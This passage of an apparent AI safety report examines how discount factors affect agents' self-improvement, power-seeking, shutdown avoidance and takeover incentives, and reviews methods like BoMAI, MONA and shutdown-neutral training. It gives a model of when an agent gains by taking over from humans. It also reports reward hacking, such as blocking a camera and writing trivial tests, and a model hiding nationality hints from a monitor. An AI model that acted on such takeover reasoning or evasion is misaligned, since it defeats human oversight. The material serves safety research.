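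The discount doesn't stop the agent from becoming faster either. By the single-rewrite rule, it would pause work for up to ten seconds to gain a thousandfold speed-up. The designer would then have to cut the half-life to a millisecond to restore the original limit on thinking. Discounting by operations would make this adjustment automatically, but it might not cover copies, since a thousand copies that each counted only their own operations could together think a thousand times as much without any of them discounting faster.

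Faster thinking shortens only part of most plans. If the phone call in the original example sets off events that take half a year, a faster AI still has to wait half a year. A steep discount therefore limits plans that depend on factories or human institutions more reliably than plans the agent can carry out entirely on computers.

### Power-seeking at different discount rates

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem about power-seeking that holds for every γ from 0 to 1, not only for γ close to 1. The paper defines a state's power as the average value an optimal agent could obtain from it across many possible reward functions, leaving out the reward for the state itself and rescaling by (1−γ)/γ. The theorem compares choices when the rewards of different states are swapped. If one choice leads to a copy of all the options that another offers,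 plus some more, the larger set is optimal under at least as many of these rearrangements as the smaller one.

In one of their examples, each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For any γ, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent must accept whatever reward it gives. A state from which the agent can either stay put or move to a neighbour and stay there has a power of 2/3, also for any γ, because the agent can choose the larger of two random rewards, which averages 2/3.

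γ does change how much those options are worth. Without the rescaling, the more flexible state's average advantage in future reward is γ/(6(1−γ)), which is 0.17 with γ = 0.5, 16.5 with γ = 0.99 and 166.5 with γ = 0.999. An impatient agent still benefits from keeping its options open, but would give up much less immediate reward to do so.

The kind of power can also change with the discount factor γ. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to more short-term power (γ near 0) and another leads to more long-term power (γ near 1).

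The connection with shutdown is narrower. The result for all γ requires strict symmetries in the environment, which few real tasks have. Turner and colleagues' more widely applicable result assumes that agents maximise average reward, the limiting case of γ = 1. Such agents tend to avoid shutdown because it leads to only one end state, while staying on leaves more end states possible. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends the swapping argument to training. If shutdown is optimal under one reward function, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting makes shutdown no longer optimal. Which states this applies to depends on γ.

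Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that counting rearranged reward functions doesn't tell us how a particular agent will behave. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that agents tend to enter it, which gives designers an easy way to retire an agent. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat Dreamland as another form of shutdown, the number of states is a poor guide to its motives. Thorstad's argument weakens the theorems as evidence that trained systems will seek power, but gives no reason to think that a low γ would prevent power-seeking.

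A low γ does work in a simple model by Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. An agent earns r per step and faces a probability p of shutdown at each step. It can take over immediately, which gives up that step's reward, costs a further C and removes the risk for good. The gain from taking over is

γr/(1−γ) − r/(1−γ(1−p)) − C

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the gain is 48.75r − C, so the agent takes over if C is less than about 49 steps' worth of reward. If C is zero, the gain is zero at γ = 1/(1+√p). With a 1% risk per step, this threshold is about 0.909, and an agent with a lower γ leaves the humans in control.

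The model assumes that a takeover takes one step and always succeeds. A slower or less reliable takeover would deter more agents. But the threshold exists only because the agent loses a step's reward while taking over. If it could keep earning during that step and C were zero, it would gain from removing the risk at any positive γ.

### Ending the agent's concern with the episode

A discount makes later rewards small but never zero. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) instead combines a hard end point with a physical barrier. Its theoretical agent, BoMAI, maximises only the reward it receives during the current episode, which has a fixed number of steps. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends if the operator leaves.

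BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, and by the time the operator acts outside, BoMAI has already received all the reward it is designed to maximize. Power outside the room therefore can't increase that reward, no matter how much power BoMAI could gain or how fast it thinks. A discount alone doesn't guarantee this, because an agent connected to the internet might gain power and use it to increase its reward within seconds.

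The agent also has to learn that outside events can't affect its reward. It might adopt a false model that predicts well inside the room but implies that outside events do affect reward. Cohen and colleagues assume that any such model, if accurate enough, needs more memory than the true one, so they penalise models for using memory. They prove that if this penalty is strong enough, the agent probably becomes and remains unambitious. It also eventually earns at least as much reward as the human mentor it learns from. As modest support for the memory assumption, they report that among above-median agents on a public leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment.

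BoMAI needs far too much computation to run, and Cohen and colleagues offer only informal arguments about how it behaves before it reaches this limit. BoMAI would also have a reason to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are right. The repair agent couldn't work in such a room because it has to change live software. It could write patches there for the operator to take out and install after the episode, but a harmful patch could still do damage.

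### Short horizons with human approval

A short horizon usually makes an agent bad at long tasks. *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by having an overseer supply the foresight. In its basic form, training maximises only the reward for the current step, equivalent to γ = 0. That reward includes the overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later, which the overseer must make without seeing the step's actual consequences.

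MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, where the agent does something early on to earn undeserved reward later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives the agent an incentive to control all its later states and rewards, while MONA gives it an incentive to control only the current ones. They also describe a version that counts rewards over the next M steps. Unlike a discount, this version can value all the rewards within those steps highly and still give no weight to later ones.

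In the Camera Dropbox test, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when a box goes in. If the agent blocks the camera first, it can push in two boxes and collect twice the reward. Suppose blocking the camera delays the first box by ten steps, and the second follows ten steps later. Ignoring the test's small penalty per step, blocking the camera earns more discounted reward if γ is above 0.953. To prevent this with a discount, a designer would need to know how long the cheat takes. MONA doesn't require this knowledge, as long as the overseer doesn't approve of blocking the camera.

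Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the MONA team's released data. The published settings use γ = 1, so the protection came from the horizon, not a discount.

| Training method | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| Best run with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

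The last row comes from Heath's own experiments, in which simple classifiers replaced the ideal overseer. The agent didn't cheat, but it usually didn't do the task either. Heath trained the agent for 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings once. The agent may have avoided cheating only because it had learned so little.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested language models. In one task, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. A model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of thorough ones. In another task, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted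 the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, and a monitor missed it. Changing the nationality did not affect the performance of the model trained with MONA.

The approval must not depend on outcomes. When the researchers based approval of each summary in the loan task on how well a frozen copy of the model then decided, the hidden hints returned. For the repair agent, an engineer should therefore approve a rewrite because the plan makes sense, not because the ticket count rose after a trial run. This gives up some useful evidence, and the agent won't learn good rewrites that the engineer can't understand.

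MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that hard-codes the expected test answers, or misleading the person who approves it. If a step has a fixed length in seconds, a faster agent can do more in it. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps well below the size at which one could do unacceptable harm. They also caution that MONA removes an incentive from training but can't guarantee that the model has no long-term goals from other sources.

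### Making the agent neutral about how long it runs

Thornley's proposal targets the resistance to shutdown that comes from preferring longer runs. A steep discount gives the agent less reason to prevent a distant shutdown, but barely affects its reason to prevent one in the next minute.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a design in which the agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. It would rather close 80 tickets than 60 in 100 minutes, but has no preference between a 100-minute run and a 1,000-minute one. Cullen and colleagues (2026) train for this with Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories, which encourages the agent to vary the run length by discounting reward for repeatedly choosing the same length, not for delay.

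They measure neutrality, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each available length, and usefulness, which compares the agent's performance with what is possible at the length it chose. In gridworlds, which are simple simulated environments made of squares, the trained agents scored close to the maximum on both.

This removes a preference that a discount leaves in place, but it doesn't limit self-improvement. Without a time discount, a repair agent that knew how long its run would last would still spend up to half of it doubling its speed. A designer worried about both shutdown and self-improvement would need a separate limit on rewrites. The agent would also have to stay neutral after each rewrite, which the gridworld experiments did not test.

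## Checking the predictions against systems that exist

The results so far describe an agent that computes a discounted value and picks the action that maximizes it. Most AI systems in use decide differently. Developers train a model by rewarding some outputs over others, and the finished model then answers questions or operates tools without, as far as anyone knows, adding up its future rewards. A discount may affect the training, the finished model's choices, both, or neither.

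### A discount in training and a preference in the trained system

During training, the discount factor γ sets how much credit an action gets for a later reward, and the algorithm makes actions with more credit more likely. The algorithm stops running when training ends, and the finished model need not contain γ in any form. The model has behaviors that earned a high discounted reward in the situations it was trained on.

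Training with different discounts can produce the same behaviour. Suppose training only offers the repair agent a choice between closing one ticket now and closing two in five minutes. Any agent with γ above 0.87 per minute should take the two, so training rewards the same behaviour with γ = 0.9 as with γ = 0.99. Later the trained agent gets a chance to double its speed by stopping for 30 minutes. A planner with γ = 0.99 would accept and one with γ = 0.9 would refuse, and the training doesn't determine which of them the agent will resemble.

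The units of time may not carry over either. Language models write in tokens (words or parts of words). A discount per token rewards short answers, and it isn't obvious what that should teach a model about waiting a month for money. The model has also learned from a lot of human writing about saving, borrowing and impatience before reward training begins. Farquhar and colleagues gave a similar warning about long-term goals in models trained with MONA.

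A planner that adds up discounted reward each time it decides, like Hibbard's theoretical agent, has the discount factor γ in its program. The theorem that an agent keeps its discount applies directly to this planner. The theorem would apply to a trained model only if the model had learned a consistent time preference and used it to judge changes to itself.

### Asking language models to choose between sooner and later

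In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) asked 16 language models to choose, for a user, between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. They varied the later sum in small steps and asked each question 20 times, swapping the order of the options in half of the trials. They then found the annual interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. The rates ran from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini (a half-life of about 18 years) to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (about 6 years).

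The choices were mostly consistent. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with a single interest rate, every model but one scored at least 0.80, and newer models tended to score higher. In a separate check with six models, giving the user any of 36 names barely changed the rate, and differences between the models explained 97.9% of the variation.

The models were choosing money for a user, so what looks like a stable preference may not be their own. A sensible adviser might use a rate near 5%, since the user could save the $100 and earn interest. Fish and colleagues also told 15 of the models to apply a stated rate between 1% and 20%, and each model's average accuracy was at least 94%, so the models can act on a discount rate that a user gives them. An 18-year half-life for a user's money doesn't imply that GPT-5 mini would stop work for 18 years to double its own speed.

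*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces a conversation that shows the same ambiguity. A user asked a model how it had arrived at its answer to a question about 20 cents now or later. The model replied that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated a discount rate commonly observed in people. A model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, but this one is at least a plausible alternative to explaining the answer by a preference for early reward.

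The shape of the discount also matters, because only some shapes are time-consistent. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, have discount curves closer to a hyperbola. A model that restarted such a curve at every step of its own work would abandon some of its plans, as the repair agent with weight 1/(1+t) did. One-off questions about money don't show whether any model does this.

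In other tests, models' choices were less consistent. An agent with any normal discount should become more willing to wait as the extra payment rises and less willing as the delay grows. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested didn't follow this pattern, including several that reason before they answer. Some of these models were small, such as Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, which may explain part of the difference from Fish and colleagues' results.

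*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later. The choices give an estimate of k (not the speed-up factor) in the formula 1/(1+kD), the weight of a reward delayed by D days. People had a k of about 0.013, so a reward lost half its weight after about 77 days. The language models had values below 0.005, so the same loss took more than 200 days. Asking the models to reason step by step made one with 4 billion parameters more impatient and one with 8 billion more patient.

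They also tested whether models understood a deadline. Each of 960 prompts offered an investor $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. If the investor's deadline was between one and five years away, only the first option could pay out in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model they studied most closely, chose the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the position of the options on the page. Of the 30 models they compared, only leading commercial ones got at least 95% right. Some smaller Claude models reached 95% with a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

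Rios-Sialer and colleagues shifted such choices by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it ran. This raised the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4, but adding the pattern more strongly made the model's writing worse. The preference in this model therefore depends on internal features that someone can change without changing γ or retraining the model.

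Developers can deliberately train a preference into a model, at least for risk. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, trained an open model towards preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices between investments then closely matched the targets. They trained it on the preference itself rather than relying on a reward for some other task to produce it. A designer could try the same with a discount rate. But across the twelve models whose existing attitudes they measured, changing the order of the options or adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two over the other.

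Wording can matter even more when a model has to price a delay. He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, asked five models which payments, from $1 to $25, would make up for a 60-minute delay to a user's appointment. They asked about users in 193 countries, with three wordings of the question. The average price GLM-5.2 accepted ranged from $1.10 for users in Africa to $6.30 for users in Europe. Mistral-Large-3's averages by continent were between $9 and $18 with two of the wordings, but with the third it set the price at $25 for every country. A company that let such a model decide whether customers should wait for a code rewrite might get a different decision by rephrasing the question.

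### Training models to reason in fewer tokens

Discounting has a clearer effect when developers use it to shorten a model's reasoning. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and training for accuracy alone can make these steps very long. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on mathematics problems with the reward

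R = γ^K · r_e + r_f

where K is the number of reasoning tokens, r_e is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r_f is a separate reward for correct formatting. This is the case of one job with one payoff, and the discount runs by tokens. The shorter of two correct answers always earns more.

The discount must not be so steep that the model gives up accuracy for brevity. Suppose a model can reason for 200 tokens and be right 80% of the time, or for 600 tokens and be right 90% of the time. The longer attempt has the higher discounted reward only if γ is above about 0.9997. Ayoub and colleagues show that when γ is close enough to 1, the discounted reward is approximately

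p · (1 − (1−γ)(L−1))

where p is the chance of success and L is the average length of a successful attempt. Accuracy then comes first, and length only breaks ties. They prove that if there are finitely many policies to choose from, some γ below 1 is always high enough. Its value depends on the problem.

| Model and test | Average tokens, undiscounted | Average tokens, discounted | Change in length | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted |
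|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 218 | 170 | −22% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 125 | 109 | −13% | 80.9% | 81.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 491 | 385 | −22% | 64.8% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 328 | 258 | −21% | 24.5% | 24.8% |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 1,134 | 716 | −37% | 51.0% | 61.0% |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 1,060 | 708 | −33% | 36.9% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AMC 2023 | 737 | 582 | −21% | 50.0% | 59.5% |
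| Qwen2.5 14B, OLYMPIAD | 798 | 684 | −14% | 35.1% | 34.8% |

Accuracy hardly changed on most tests and rose by about ten points on AMC 2023, though the experiments don't show why. The researchers' method of choosing γ helps explain why accuracy didn't fall much. They tried several values, kept those that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, and reported the one with the shortest answers. They also gave discounted models extra attempts during training where needed, so that both versions learned from a similar amount of text. In a separate experiment with Qwen3 1.7B, steeper discounts shortened the answers further but could lower accuracy.

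A model trained on discounted reward can shorten its output even when this makes its answers worse. When the discount covered the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 points, because the model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers. If training changed the model too quickly, it could learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. Ayoub and colleagues therefore discounted only the reasoning and penalised large departures from a recent version of the model.

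A fixed penalty for each token lowers the reward for a wrong answer, while a discount does not, however long the answer is. Suppose a hard problem needs 1,000 tokens of reasoning and the model has a 10% chance of solving it. With γ = 0.9998, the attempt is worth 0.082 and a quick wrong answer is worth zero, so the model should try. With a penalty of 0.0002 per token, the attempt is worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the model should give up at once. The discount also never makes a correct answer worth less than zero. For easy problems and very small penalties, the two methods give similar values. Ayoub and colleagues expect several published length penalties to put accuracy first and length second in the same way.

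Counting tokens leaves out how long a user waits for each one. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) adds the cost of waiting to the fees for running a model, valuing the user's time at the average wage. On a set of coding tasks, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort setting cost $1.24 per task in fees and $4.62 with waiting included. Across the agent tasks compared, waiting made up between 58% and 98% of the total cost. If reward is discounted by tokens, shortening this wait with faster hardware does not increase the discounted reward.

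These experiments confirm that a discount can make a trained system finish sooner, but not that the system now prefers early reward. Ayoub and colleagues used γ as a training setting, and nobody tested whether the resulting models would accept a delay in exchange for a later gain. A model could learn to write shorter proofs this way and still recommend the same savings plan as it did before training.

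### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Some existing systems change their own programs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes one that starts with a single coding agent. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive, and the parent edits its own code to add a feature. The system then scores the new agent on a coding benchmark. It adds the agents it discovers to the archive, so later rounds can build on several lines of descent. Schmidhuber's design requires a proof that a rewrite is worthwhile, whereas this system relies on test scores. As *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes, the language model behind the agents stays fixed, so the rewrites change only the program around it.

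An agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Wang and colleagues built the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) to address this problem. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the system judges an agent by the combined performance of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. The system turns each clade's record into a range of plausible success rates, draws one rate at random from each range, and expands the clade with the highest draw. A clade with little evidence therefore still gets chosen sometimes. By this report's calculation, if one clade has succeeded in 8 of 10 tests and another in 1 of 2, the second gets the higher draw about one time in six, assuming all success rates were equally likely at the start.

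The growth law dc/dt = g·c^φ could not represent this problem, because it used one number for both the agent's present reward rate and its ability to improve. Suppose the repair agent can make only one of two instant rewrites. The first makes it 20% faster. The second makes it 5% faster and cuts the time needed for a later doubling of speed from 60 minutes to 30. With γ = 0.99 per minute, the first leads to a value of 131 and the second to 155, so the agent should choose the second despite its lower immediate score. With γ = 0.9, neither doubling is worth stopping for, and the first rewrite is better, with a value of 12 against 10.5. The weight given to the quality of descendants should therefore depend on the discount. The clade measure combines the descendants' results but doesn't give less weight to those that take longer to appear.

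Wang and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that a system that knew the true value of this measure could imitate a Gödel machine. Real systems have to estimate it from a limited number of tests.

Later designs let agents change more of the process. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that tells an agent what to improve, and the agent can't edit it. The system keeps getting better at improving itself only if skill at coding tasks carries over to rewriting its own code. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes that procedure editable too. Live-SWE-Agent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places in the same line of work, builds new tools for itself while solving a software problem. Time spent on a tool delays the answer, so its trade-off is closer to the repair agent's. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (August 2026) is another design in this family.

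AI also speeds up the code that developers use to train it. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Novikov and colleagues presented in 2025, has sped up parts of Google's training code. As with the repair agent's subroutine, the time saved over a whole training run depends on how much of the run those parts take up.

Anthropic's measure of how much its models can speed up training code rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. If an agent's reward rate rose by the same factors, the 3-times speedup would justify a stop of 1.6 half-lives and the 52-times speedup a stop of 5.7. With the repair agent's half-life of 69 minutes, those stops would last under two hours and about six and a half hours. But the figures measure how much faster a model makes a particular program, not how much faster the model does its other work.

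People decided that all these systems should look for improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites an agent in every round because its designers wrote the loop that way, and its agents have no other work that earns them reward in the meantime. None of these systems is known to weigh a discounted lifetime of reward. Their results help to estimate k, the size of available speed-ups, and T, the time needed to make them, but don't show whether an agent would choose to make them.

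### A test of the one-rewrite rule

A direct test would give a learning agent a job that earns steady reward and an optional rewrite that interrupts it. Suppose the agent works through a simulated ticket queue and can press a button at any time. Pressing the button stops all work for T minutes, then multiplies the agent's speed by k. For each k, researchers would vary T to find the longest stop the agent accepts. By the one-rewrite rule, that stop should last ln k / ρ.

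Researchers could check part of the rule without knowing the agent's discount rate ρ. The longest stop a discounting agent accepts for a fourfold speed-up should be exactly twice the longest it accepts for a doubling, because ln 4 is twice ln 2. For an agent that counts all reward equally up to a fixed end, the fourfold stop should be only 1.5 times as long, if the agent gets both offers at the same point in the run. An average-reward agent should accept a stop of any length for either speed-up.

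To distinguish a training discount from a learned preference, the researchers should train several agents with different values of γ and then offer them rewrites they have not seen. For example, they could train with speed-ups of 1.5 and 3 and test with 2 and 10. If the agents have learned something like the rule, their limits for the new speed-ups should be close to ln k / ρ. An agent that has only memorised which offers were worth accepting may respond to the new ones almost at random.

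Another group of agents could train without a discount but with a 1% chance per minute that the run ends. In theory, they should accept the same stops as agents with γ = 0.99 and no such risk. A difference would show that the agents hadn't fully learned the risk, or that training hadn't produced the preference that γ describes.

The clock needs a separate experiment, in which the queue waits for the agent and a rewrite costs a small fee in reward instead of time. Each of these upgrades changes only one of the three quantities that a discount might count:

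| Upgrade | Seconds per ticket | Decisions per ticket | Operations per ticket | Agent with a reason to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same code on hardware twice as fast | Half | Same | Same | One that discounts by seconds |
| Half as many decisions, each taking twice the work | Same | Half | Same | One that discounts by decisions |
| Code with half the operations, on hardware half as fast | Same | Same | Half | One that discounts by operations |

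The instructions to a language model would have to specify which clock applies. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) distinguishes two clocks in simulated bargaining between a buyer and a seller. The prompt sets a discount for each round of offers, while the company that an agent represents has its own discount over real time. A round between language models takes seconds, but software delays and human approval may make each step much longer in a real business. Following a discount in the prompt, as the models in *EconEvals* did, shows only that a model can apply one. The researchers would also need to run the test with no stated discount, and with real consequences for the reward that trained the model.

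The results would be noisiest near the limit, where accepting and refusing have almost the same value. With a half-life of an hour, an agent whose estimates were off by 5% could misjudge the longest stop worth accepting by about four minutes. The researchers should therefore repeat each offer many times, vary the order and wording, and include some offers with an obvious answer. For example, any agent with a positive discount rate should refuse a stop that brings no speed-up and accept an instant doubling of its speed with no risk or other drawback.

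They should also record what the agent does during the stop. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) proposes estimating, for each minute that a language model waits for a larger reward, the chance that it gives up. In the ticket queue, the remaining wait gets shorter every minute once an agent starts a rewrite of known length, so the agent should become less likely to quit. If it often quit halfway, its decision to start would be weak evidence that it had weighed the delay against the later reward.

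Current systems could attempt a more realistic version. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could handle work that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours. Researchers could let such an agent edit a copy of its own tools in a closed environment, with any time spent on edits taken from its time for the queued work. They would tell the agent that it may make changes but not ask it to, since an agent that improves its code on request might just be following instructions.
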